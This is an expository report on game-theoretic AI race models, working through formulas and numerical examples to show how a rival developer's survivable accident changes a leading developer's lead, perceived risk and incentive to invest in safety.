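# AI race models and how a rival's accident changes incentives to slow down

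## What a race model contains and what a rival's accident changes

An AI race model is a game-theoretic model in which developers, which may be companies or states, trade safety or caution against the chance or the profit of being ahead. Economists and AI safety researchers use these models to study when competition leads developers to take risks they would all prefer to avoid. Much of the mathematics comes from the study of patent races, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists work by Loury (1979) and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) among its forerunners. Tan (2025) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a firm in that older literature can lose no more than the money it has invested. AI race models add a disaster that one developer can cause and that harms everyone.

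Suppose developer A, the leader, has more capable systems than its rival, B, which is some months behind. B then has a serious accident of the kind that AI developers disclosed in 2026, and both developers survive it, so the race can go on. A now has reason to think the technology is more dangerous than it had believed, and it is probably further ahead than before. The evidence of danger may make A more cautious. The larger lead may do the same, because A can delay with less risk of being overtaken, but it may also make pressing on more attractive.

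### What every race model needs

A race model needs a measure of capability, meaning how far each developer has got. If a is A's capability and b is B's, then A's lead is a − b. In some models capability is given at the start, and in others it builds up over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. Speed one is racing, speed zero is pausing, and pacing is a speed in between, at which a firm advances only as fast as safety does.

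Race models represent safety in several ways. The simplest is a level that each developer picks for itself, as in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In Tan's model, safety comes from waiting, and the probability that a system is safe after τ years of research is 1 − exp(−kτ), where k is the rate of learning. If k were 0.2, one year of research would give an 18% chance of a safe system and five years would give 63%. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety is a threshold that advances at a fixed rate, which neither firm can speed up. These choices affect what A can do with a longer lead. Waiting improves A's own system in Tan's model, whereas in the threshold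 model it lets outside safety research catch up.

In all the versions, developers divide their effort between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes this as a safety-performance tradeoff.

A race model may give the prize for being ahead to the winner alone. Tan assumes something close to this for two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform all human cognitive tasks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout the race, and each earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. How much a developer minds losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and measure it from 0, where a team does not mind who wins,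 to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster.

In a race model, a disaster ruins everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the 2013 model sets every firm's payoff to zero after a disaster, which implies that it harms them all equally. In models that run over time, disaster arrives at a hazard rate, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines as the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. Even a low rate adds up over time. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

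Finally, a model needs a rule for predicting what the developers will do. The rule is that they will reach an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. In an equilibrium, two developers may both race even though both would prefer that neither did, because each would lose by slowing down first. Some models have more than one equilibrium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria over a middle range of risk.

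### An accident is not a disaster

The accident at B is survivable, but the main race models contain no survivable accident from which other developers learn, so they are hard to apply here. In the 2013 model, the teams choose their safety once, and the race then ends in success or disaster. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 papers, the firms know the hazard from the start, so they have nothing to learn about it, and the only possible accident ends all profits.

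Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, come closest to modelling an accident that strikes only one developer. Developers who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a personal setback that wipes out what they have earned. One who ignores safety half of the time runs half of the risk. In a short race where unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the group once the probability of a setback passes 0.33, yet developers who imitate success tend toward safety only when it passes 0.78. The risk of a setback works as a deterrent, but the players do not learn from each other's setbacks. The only strategy that reacts to the other side copies its last move, safe or unsafe, regardless of whether an accident followed. In the experimental race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players cannot react to a rival's setback because the game draws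 for one only after the race has ended, and only for the winner.

Tan discusses "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ruin. He treats a warning shot as a reason for the players to raise their estimate of how bad a full disaster would be, but not as something that sets any of them back in the race.

The analyst therefore has to add the accident from outside the model, by solving the model with the old numbers, changing those that the accident would affect, and solving it again. This is reasonable for an accident that nobody foresaw, but it leaves out the possibility that A expected B to have an accident and was already waiting to learn from it. (Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which waiting does permit learning.) The method also can't determine which equilibrium the developers end up in when the new numbers allow two.

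### What the accident changes

The accident changes A's perceived risk, which is the probability A assigns to disaster, though the true probability may be unchanged. How much A should revise its estimate depends on the accident's cause. If the cause is something all advanced systems have in common, A faces the same danger and the risk is shared. If the cause is B's own carelessness, A may conclude that only B is dangerous. Tan's notation can represent this difference because it gives a developer one probability that its own system is safe and another that its rival's is safe.

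The accident also sets B back. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the hazard depends only on the capability frontier, which is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. As long as A is ahead, a setback to B changes B's position and both firms' profits but not the danger. The size of the setback is therefore separate from the change in perceived risk. B might lose a year to lawsuits over an accident that taught A nothing about the technology, or only a week over an accident that frightened engineers across the industry.

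A rival's accident, and the investigation after it, can also reveal how far the rival had come. Developers keep their best systems internal for some time before release, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag. Suppose developer A believes it leads developer B by twelve months. B then has an accident that sets it back five months, and the investigation finds that B's internal system had been only four months behind. A's lead has grown from four months to nine, but A had thought it was twelve, so A could feel more pressed than before the accident. Tan considers the effect of such information separately from accidents. In his account, proof that a rival will stay far behind for a long time lets the leader stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the risks on their merits, while a laggard who learns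 that the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into three parts, which come from discounting the future, the hazard developers impose on each other, and the contest itself. A rival's accident would change a developer's view of the hazard and its position in the contest, but would give it no obvious reason to discount the future differently.

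### Lost capability, a temporary halt and permanent exit

B may lose capability, for example because it has to delete a model and retrain from an earlier one. It may instead keep all its capability but halt for a time, or it may leave the race for good. The table uses a hypothetical case in which A starts six months ahead, everyone still developing moves at the same speed, and the loss or halt amounts to six months.

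| What happens to B | A's lead just after the accident | Six months later, if A races | Six months later, if A pauses | How long A can pause before B draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 6 months | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| Lost capability | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Temporary halt | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Permanent exit | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | No limit |

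By this count, lost capability and a temporary halt give A the same room to pause, but their effects can differ. A can plan around a loss, which is over by the time A hears of it, but has to guess when a halt will end, because that depends on B or a regulator. During a halt, B also keeps its existing products and the income from them, which it might not if it had lost its best model. B can also offer to stay halted while A slows down, but it can't make a similar offer about capability it has already lost.

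The results of race models also depend on whether a firm that stops can resume. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that it cannot, and they derive an upper limit on how far the technology will go under perfect information. They say this limit no longer applies if stopping is reversible, because a rival's threat to resume could keep the race going beyond it. The same threat could also support an earlier stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes reversible pauses throughout. Results about a rival's permanent exit therefore do not necessarily apply to a rival that has suspended work for two months.

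If a third developer, C, is one month behind B, then B's exit extends A's lead over its nearest competitor by only one month. B's researchers and computers may also end up at C.

An accident at the leader has different effects. If A is again six months ahead and its accident sets its capability back nine months, B now leads by three months. The frontier also drops by six months, to B's level, so in a model where danger depends on the frontier, the accident directly reduces the danger, which an accident at B cannot do. If the accident only makes A halt, A's lead shrinks, and the frontier doesn't move until B passes A.

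### Danger from advancing and danger from existing systems

How much a pause achieves depends on where the danger comes from. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the usual distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates with time, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. For AI, the systems developers have already built pose a state risk, and advancing further poses a step risk, which is the only one of the two that a pause removes.

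*Racing to Ruin* assumes that developing the technology creates danger but using it does not. A firm that stops developing therefore keeps its profits, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. The risk behaves as if disaster strikes when the frontier crosses an unknown threshold. B's accident is awkward evidence for A, because A has already passed B's level of capability without disaster. The accident can frighten A only by changing A's view of the risk at higher levels of capability.

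*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats existing systems as dangerous whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold, so disaster can strike while a paused leader waits for safety to catch up. Suppose the leader is one unit above the threshold, safety advances by half a unit a year, and the hazard is 10% a year at any level above the threshold. The wait lasts two years, with an 18% chance of disaster. If B's accident convinces A that the hazard is 20% a year, that chance becomes 33%. Racing through the same two years would be no more dangerous, because the hazard in this example doesn't rise with the frontier. The benefit of pausing comes afterwards, when a paused leader is safe and a racing one is still exposed.

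Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a harsher case in *Racing to Ruin*, in which the danger from existing systems never goes away. In their main model, a firm level with its rival wants to stop once the proportional growth in profit from further development no longer exceeds the hazard rate λ. If the hazard persists after stopping, the firm faces it either way, so the only downside of further development is a permanent increase in that hazard. The firm then stops when proportional profit growth is no more than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with further development and r is the firm's discount rate.

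The same accident can have opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose profits grow 10% a year, r is 5%, λ′ is 1.5 percentage points a year, and an accident raises the perceived hazard from 5% to 15%. If danger comes only from advancing, the firm races before the accident, because 10% growth exceeds the 5% hazard, and wants to stop afterward, because the hazard is now 15%. If the danger persists, profit growth must exceed 0.015/0.10, or 15%, to justify racing, so the firm wants to stop before the accident. Afterward the threshold falls to 0.015/0.20, or 7.5%, and the firm wants to race because it has less of a future to protect. This is a brief extension of the main model, and it assumes that firms care only about their own profits. A developer that also counted the harm to everyone else would have more to lose.

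Trammell and Aschenbrenner take society's perspective rather than a competitor's. They show that if technology stagnates at a level where the hazard is positive, catastrophe eventually occurs. In the 2025 version of their paper, they criticise the common assumption that stagnation is perfectly safe. This assumption is false if any risky technology already exists.

A therefore needs to know what went wrong at B before it can know what a pause would do. If the accident happened while B was training or testing something new, A can avoid repeating it by not taking the same step. If a released system caused the accident, A probably already runs something comparable, since it is ahead. Pausing development would leave that system in place, so A would have to repair or withdraw it.

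Either way, the accident changes A's belief about the danger and its distance from its nearest competitor, and neither change has a fixed effect on how fast A wants to go. When do the two together lead A to slow down, and when does the wider lead counteract the effect of A's fear?

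## A larger lead as room for safety: the "Racing to the precipice" model

In one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, a leader puts more effort into safety as its lead grows. Armstrong and colleagues circulated the model as a technical report in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it with first formalising the race to the bottom on AI safety. The model can be solved by hand, so it is a good starting point for adding accidents.

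The model has n teams, which could be companies or states. Each has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works is the winner's own s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

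Because safety is subtracted from a team's score, taking every precaution lowers the score as much as losing one unit of capability. If taking every precaution would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is a lead of two months. μ measures how widely capabilities vary compared with the score a team loses by being fully safe. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

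### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They defend this odd assumption by pointing out that AI organisations know what resources they have but don't know how hard AI is to build. If all teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

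In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Weighing gain against risk as before, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are safer. In the third case, every team's capability is public. Safety depends only on Δ, the leader's lead over the second team, and equals Δ/e. In all three cases, safety cannot exceed 1. The table shows the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

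| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster when μ is low | Chance of disaster when μ is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), for μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) |

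With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 0% when teams know nothing about capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. Doubling μ changes these to 0%, 19% and 23%. Ignorance is safest both times, which Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is risky only if every team is weak, and this becomes less likely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which remains fairly common as μ grows.

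A setback to a rival changes the leader's choice of safety only in the public case, because in the other two the leader cannot see its lead. A rival's exit can change that choice even when the lead is hidden, because it lowers n, the number of teams. With enmity e = 0.5, a leader that knows only its own capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.45 against two rivals and 0.6 against one.

An accident might also move the teams from the second case to the third, if the investigation makes their capabilities public. With one remaining rival, that same leader chooses a safety of 0.6 before capabilities are revealed. If the rival's capability turns out to be 0.7, the lead is 0.2 and the leader's safety falls to 0.4. If it is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.8.

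### How a lead turns into safety

The public case has the simplest derivation, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* makes it easier to follow by writing out the payoffs. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the second team needs the higher score, so its safety must be just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ, which is also its payoff. If it doesn't try to win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team gets (1 − e)s.

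The second team therefore undercuts the leader when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can add precautions up to Δ/e without provoking the second team, but beyond that point it loses the race. Since a winner's payoff is its own safety, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team would get 0.2 by undercutting and the same by standing aside (half of 0.4). If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the second team would undercut, because that would give it 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get by standing aside.

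The result needs a rule for ties. Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), which borrows these race rules, gives ties to the leader. Under that rule the public case has many equilibria, one for every level of the leader's safety from Δ to Δ/e, and Armstrong and colleagues report the safest. There is good reason to prefer that one because in all the others, the second team chooses a safety level so low that it would be better off losing to a more careful leader than winning. Still, the formula gives the best the leader can do against a sensible rival, and a leader would do worse against a rival that has committed to being reckless.

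### A setback to the second team, and to the third

If the second team has an accident that reduces its capability by 0.1, the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. In the ten-month example, the leader spends two more months on precautions when its rival loses one month. The leader's safety rises by 1/e times the rival's setback, so the same setback adds more safety when the teams are on better terms.

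The second team also gains, because it would have lost anyway and now loses to a safer winner. Its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.3, not counting any damage from the accident itself. The second team would therefore be willing to give up some capability if it could do so visibly. This no longer holds at e = 1, because the second team then gets nothing even if the other team wins safely.

Once the lead reaches e, the leader already chooses total safety, so further setbacks to its rivals don't make it any safer. If e = 0.5, for example, increasing the lead from 0.5 to 0.8 has no effect on safety.

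With three teams, only the leader's nearest rival affects how much safety the leader chooses. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. If an accident takes the third team from 0.7 to 0.3, the leader's safety stays at 0.4, because the second team's choice is unchanged. If an accident instead takes the second team from 0.8 to 0.5, the third team becomes the nearest rival, at a distance of 0.3, and the leader's safety rises to 0.6. The rise would be larger with only two teams, because the lead would then be 0.5 and the leader could choose total safety.

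Adding teams makes a close race more likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% when every team's capability is public. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk, but because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. Five teams are more dangerous than two at μ = 1 (72% against 56%) but slightly less dangerous at μ = 4 (4.0% against 4.7%), because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

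### Adding perceived risk

So far, the accident has changed only the lead. "Racing to the precipice" has no separate measure of how dangerous the technology is, because it assumes that a winning team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. This report extends the model by adding θ, the probability of disaster if the winner takes no precautions. The chance of disaster becomes θ(1 − s), and setting θ = 1 gives the original model. A frightening accident raises developers' estimate of θ.

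The derivation has the same steps. If the leader wins with safety s, the chance that all goes well is q = 1 − θ(1 − s). If the second team undercuts, its safety is lower by Δ and the chance is q − θΔ. The second team is indifferent when q − θΔ = (1 − e)q, which gives q = θΔ/e. Putting the definition of q back in and solving for s gives

s = 1 − 1/θ + Δ/e.

This formula needs a lower limit of Δ as well as the upper limit of 1. The second team cannot take less than zero precautions, so it can never beat a leader whose safety is no greater than its lead. For θ = 0.75, Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the formula gives 0.07, so the leader's safety is 0.2 instead. The table uses e = 0.5 throughout. Its last column shows the chance of disaster if the accident changes only beliefs and the true θ is 0.75 all along.

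| θ the teams believe in | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster, as the teams see it | Chance of disaster if the true θ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 64% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 53% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 46% | 38% |

The accident's two effects, more fear and a wider lead, together add 0.29 to the leader's safety, more than the sum of the 0.09 and 0.10 they add separately. At θ = 0.75 the second team is so willing to gamble that the leader stays at or near the lower limit on safety, and part of the extra fear has no effect. With e = 0.5, fear doesn't raise the leader's safety until θ passes 1/(1 + Δ). A wider lead lowers that threshold, from 0.83 for a lead of 0.2 to 0.77 for a lead of 0.3, so a smaller increase in fear is enough to make the leader safer.

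These thresholds are high. With e = 0.5, changes in θ below one half do not affect the leader, so an accident that convinced everyone that a careless project had a 30% chance of disaster instead of 15% would not change the race. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead whatever θ is. Tan similarly concludes that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a warning shot has little effect on the pressure to deploy first unless it changes what the players stand to win or lose.

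The leader's safety level depends on the second team's belief about the danger. Only the second team's choice appears in the derivation, because the leader always wants as much safety as it can have without losing, however large or small it thinks the danger is. If B's accident frightens A, the leader, but B dismisses it as a fluke, θ stays at 0.75. With a lead of 0.3, A's safety is then 0.30, rather than the 0.49 it would be if B shared A's fear. B had the accident and probably knows most about it, but it may also have the strongest reasons to play it down.

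The race can become safer if the technology is more dangerous and the teams know it. Above the threshold, the chance that all goes well is θΔ/e, which increases with θ. With a lead of 0.2, that chance rises from 36% at θ = 0.9 to 40% at θ = 1, because the second team becomes less willing to gamble. Currie finds the same pattern in his version, where greater danger sometimes leaves both teams better off.

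### A second team that keeps trying

The second team has been easy to deter because the team with the highest score always wins. Roussel and colleagues replace that rule with a probability of winning, in a preprint about two states racing toward superintelligence. A larger lead makes the leader more likely to win, but the other state always has some chance. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of disaster. The harm from a disaster is C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, so a disaster can be far worse than losing.

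The formulas in "Racing to the precipice" can be applied to the same setback. Suppose the winner takes everything, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, and C = 1. With a lead of 0.2, a leader facing a racing rival pauses only if C is at least 1.35, so both states race and the chance of disaster is 15%. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses regardless of C. The laggard keeps racing and wins about 18% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 3%.

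The setback, however, has made the laggard less willing to pause. Before the accident, it would have joined a pausing leader if C had been at least 3.6, but now C must be at least 3.9. The laggard has less to lose by racing because it is now less likely to win if it pauses. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people who fall behind are more inclined to choose unsafe development. In the 2013 model, they should become more careful. With e = 0.5, a second team that drops from 0.2 behind to 0.3 behind after an accident raises its own safety from 0.2 to 0.3. If it instead abandons all precautions, the leader can choose a safety of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which is less than the 0.4 it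 had before the accident, even though its lead has grown. The safety benefit of the accident therefore depends on the second team accepting that it has lost rather than cutting its precautions.

### One choice, made at the same moment

Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until none wants to go further. Their mathematical model includes only the end of that process, when all the teams choose once, simultaneously.

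The order in which the teams choose matters a great deal. If the second team had to commit to a level of safety before the leader chose, it could not win, because the leader could always match that level and stay ahead. Its best move would be to take ample precautions and let the leader be completely safe. A rival whose accident had forced it into strict and visible safety rules might be in roughly this position.

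If the leader had to commit first, a wider lead could make the race more dangerous by giving the leader a reason to stay in. With e = 0.5 and a lead of only 0.1, the leader could win with a safety of 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It would do better to choose total safety and lose to a rival with a safety of just under 0.9, for a payoff of about 0.45. If an accident then widened the lead to 0.3, winning with a safety of 0.6 would become the better option, and the chance of disaster would rise from about 10% to 40%. Few developers seem likely to step aside like this, but the calculation shows how much the original result depends on simultaneous choice.

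A game with a single choice also can't represent a rival's recovery. Lost capability counts in full even if the rival could rebuild it within weeks, and a temporary halt counts only if it leaves the rival less capable at the moment of choice. Before using a larger lead to take more precautions, a leader in a real race would have to ask how long that lead would last. Roussel and colleagues, whose race also ends with the first winner, note that the loser might go on to build its own system, so the risk would no longer depend only on the winner's safety.

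### No reward for speed except winning

The most important premise for the question of accidents is that the leader gains nothing from speed once it is sure of winning. Its payoff is then s, which is highest at total safety (s = 1), so it accepts less safety only because of competitors. A setback to the second team can therefore only reduce the pressure on the leader, and the model cannot show a leader using its larger lead to press ahead.

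Currie relaxes this premise by letting the use of AI raise consumption as well as risk. In his central example, each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth and 1% to the risk. A leader without a serious competitor then chooses 40 units, which gives a 67% chance of survival. With a lead of 1.8 and an enmity of 0.3, competition pushes it to 139 units and a 25% chance. Doubling the lead to 3.6 brings it back to 40 units, and a larger lead reduces the risk no further, because the leader would choose 40 units even without a serious competitor. The paper is a student draft with rough parameter values, so the pattern deserves more weight than the figures.

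Even in this version, developers gain from speed only through the final outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also earn profits during the race, so a leader can gain more than safety from a wider lead.

### If the accident raises enmity or strikes the leader

An accident can also change how the developers regard each other. The leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity, so safety stays the same if both rise by the same proportion. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while e goes from 0.5 to 0.75, safety remains at 0.4. If e goes to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3. The model gives all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. The leader's safety therefore doesn't change if only the leader grows more hostile toward a careless rival. For a given lead, it falls if the rival starts to dread the leader's victory, perhaps because the rival expects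 the leader to exploit its weakness.

Lower enmity, like a larger lead, lets the leader be safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes that firms pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that they gain less by beating a rival. Suppose firms pledge half the prize, and regard that money going to good causes instead of to themselves as 40% as bad as disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of 0.31, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of 0.64. Without the pledge, the leader would need a lead of 0.32 to be that safe.

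An accident that strikes the leader is most dangerous when it leaves the two teams level. Suppose the leader is at 1.0 and the second team at 0.8, again with e = 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. An accident that sets the leader back by 0.1 halves its lead and lowers its safety to 0.2. A setback of 0.2 leaves the teams level, and safety falls to zero. A setback of 0.5 puts the second team ahead by 0.3, and it chooses a safety of 0.6, so the race is safer than before the accident.

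If the leader has an accident, the added fear may not make up for the lost lead. In the version with θ, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and a θ of 0.75 has a safety level of 0.20. If its accident halves the lead and raises θ to 0.9, its safety level falls to 0.10, because with a lead of only 0.1, the second team would still gamble unless θ were above 0.91.

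## Higher perceived risk: shared by all developers or specific to the rival

How much a rival's accident should raise the leader's estimate of the danger depends on what the leader believed before. The increase can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose A, the leader, thinks developers have accidents at a rate of either 0.30 or 0.05 per period and considers the two equally likely, so its expected rate is 0.175. B, the rival, then has an accident. Accidents are six times as common at the higher rate, so A should now consider that rate six times as likely as the lower one. The probability of the higher rate rises to 86%, and A's expected rate rises to about 0.264.

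The rise in A's expected rate equals the variance of A's beliefs about the rate divided by their mean, so a developer that is sure of the rate would not change its estimate after an accident. The most complacent developers should react most strongly. If A had given the higher rate a probability of 10%, the accident would double its expected rate from 0.075 to 0.15, whereas at 90% the expected rate would rise only from 0.275 to 0.295.

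A also learns from periods without accidents. If A starts from even odds and B then has no accidents for five periods, A's expected rate falls from 0.175 to 0.095. An accident in the sixth period raises it to 0.191, only slightly above where it started. Most of that increase reverses the earlier fall, though the accident may feel like a revelation to A's staff.

Race models use the probability of disaster, not the accident rate. If A thinks one accident in ten would become a disaster, its perceived risk rises from 1.75% to 2.6% per period. But because B's accident was survivable, A might conclude that accidents are easier to contain than it had thought. If it lowered its estimate of the share that become disasters from 10% to 6.6%, its perceived risk would not change. A's perceived risk feeds into θ in the extended version of "Racing to the precipice", and into the hazard rate in models that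 run over time.

### How far the leader resembles its rival

So far A has assumed that it and B have the same accident rate. Let ρ be the probability A gives to that assumption. If the two rates are unrelated, A learns nothing about its own rate from B's accident, and its expected rate for its own systems stays at 0.175. Averaging over the two possibilities gives A an estimate for itself of 0.175 + 0.089ρ, which is 0.264 if ρ is 1, about 0.22 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.19 if ρ is 0.2. Its estimate for B is 0.264 in every case, so when ρ is low, A thinks B is more dangerous than itself.

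A clean record justifies some of this confidence. Suppose A starts with ρ at 0.5 and has gone five periods without an accident when B has one in its first period. This difference is more likely if the two developers have different accident rates, so ρ should fall to about 0.35. An investigation would usually be better evidence, because it can show whether A relies on the same component or method that failed at B.

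The aircraft industry provides an example of shared risk. After investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350. Keller and Rady (2015) use this case in *Breakdowns* to introduce a general theory of learning from other people's failures.

In their game, each player divides its effort between a safe technology with a known cost and a risky one that may be good or bad. A bad technology breaks down more often than a good one. The risky technology's quality is the same for all players, so ρ is 1, and everyone sees every breakdown. When any player has a breakdown, the probability that the technology is bad jumps from p to λ₁p/(λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)), where λ₁ and λ₀ are the breakdown rates of a bad and a good technology. With rates of 0.30 and 0.05, the probability jumps from 50% to 86%, as before. Between breakdowns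 it falls gradually, and it falls faster the more the players use the risky technology.

A breakdown harms only the player that has it, but every player learns from it, so each would rather learn from somebody else's. Suppose the safe technology costs 1 a year and the discount rate is 10%. A good risky technology never fails, while a bad one fails at a rate of 0.3 a year and costs 10 each time. Two players minimising their joint costs would use the risky technology as long as the probability that it is bad was below 78%. Acting separately, they use it full-time only below 47%. Between 47% and 72%, each uses it part of the time and hopes the other will do more of the testing. A single player would stop at 67%, so having a second player also encourages some experimentation, because an uneventful trial by one player makes the other more willing to experiment.

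Developers in an AI race have the same incentive to let others take the risk as in Keller and Rady's model, but it is weaker. A developer that waits would give up any advantage from being first, which the model leaves out. And if A lets B try something dangerous, A avoids the harm from an accident that affects only B, but a disaster would harm A too.

### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

Tan builds his model on this last point. Two states can each deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. He calls that state the Leader, whether or not it was ahead in capability, so "first mover" is clearer here. V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of the investment, and π is the probability that the AGI is safe. D is what a disaster costs each state, and S is the share of V that goes to the second mover. The payoffs are:

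First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as going first is better than going second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when the state compares them. What remains is a threshold for the value of AGI:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

If I = 10, S = 0 and π = 0.8, a state deploys once V reaches 12.5, however terrible a disaster would be.

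Suppose D is 50 and V is 20. The first mover expects to lose 4, since its expected prize of 16 is less than its expected disaster loss of 10 plus its investment of 10. It deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 10 by moving second. The first mover breaks even when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 12.5 to 25, the "suicide region". If D doubles to 100, the upper threshold rises to 37.5 and the lower one doesn't change. Greater danger therefore widens the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss.

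Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first stays safe. The state risks the cost of a disaster, D, only if it strikes, so the threshold is (I + (1 − π)D)/π and rises with D.

Because D cancels in the AGI race, he expects warning shots to do little to slow it unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. He proposes two ways to change them. One is to make a developer post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. In the example, collateral of 25 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 18.75 if the expected forfeit is (1 − π) times the collateral, as in his formula. The other is to share the prize. Giving the second mover a quarter of V would raise the threshold to 25.

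### Testing the claim about warning shots

D correctly cancels within the model, but π does not, and an accident seems at least as likely to change beliefs about π as about D. Developers already knew that a disaster would be very bad. They learn from B's accident that one is more likely than they had thought.

If the accident lowers π from 0.8 to 0.7 for both states, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 14.3, because a less likely prize must be larger to justify the same investment. If the value of AGI grows 20% a year, this delays deployment by about nine months, or by less if safety research raises π in the meantime. In Tan's model, an accident can therefore slow the race without any change in policy.

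However, the delay arises only because deployment requires an investment. If the investment I were zero, the threshold would be zero for any π. The delay also affects only states close to the threshold. If V is already 20, π would have to fall below 0.5 before either state held back. The states that do wait a little longer then deploy at worse odds, and the suicide region becomes wider because the break-even value rises from 25 to 35.7, faster than the threshold does.

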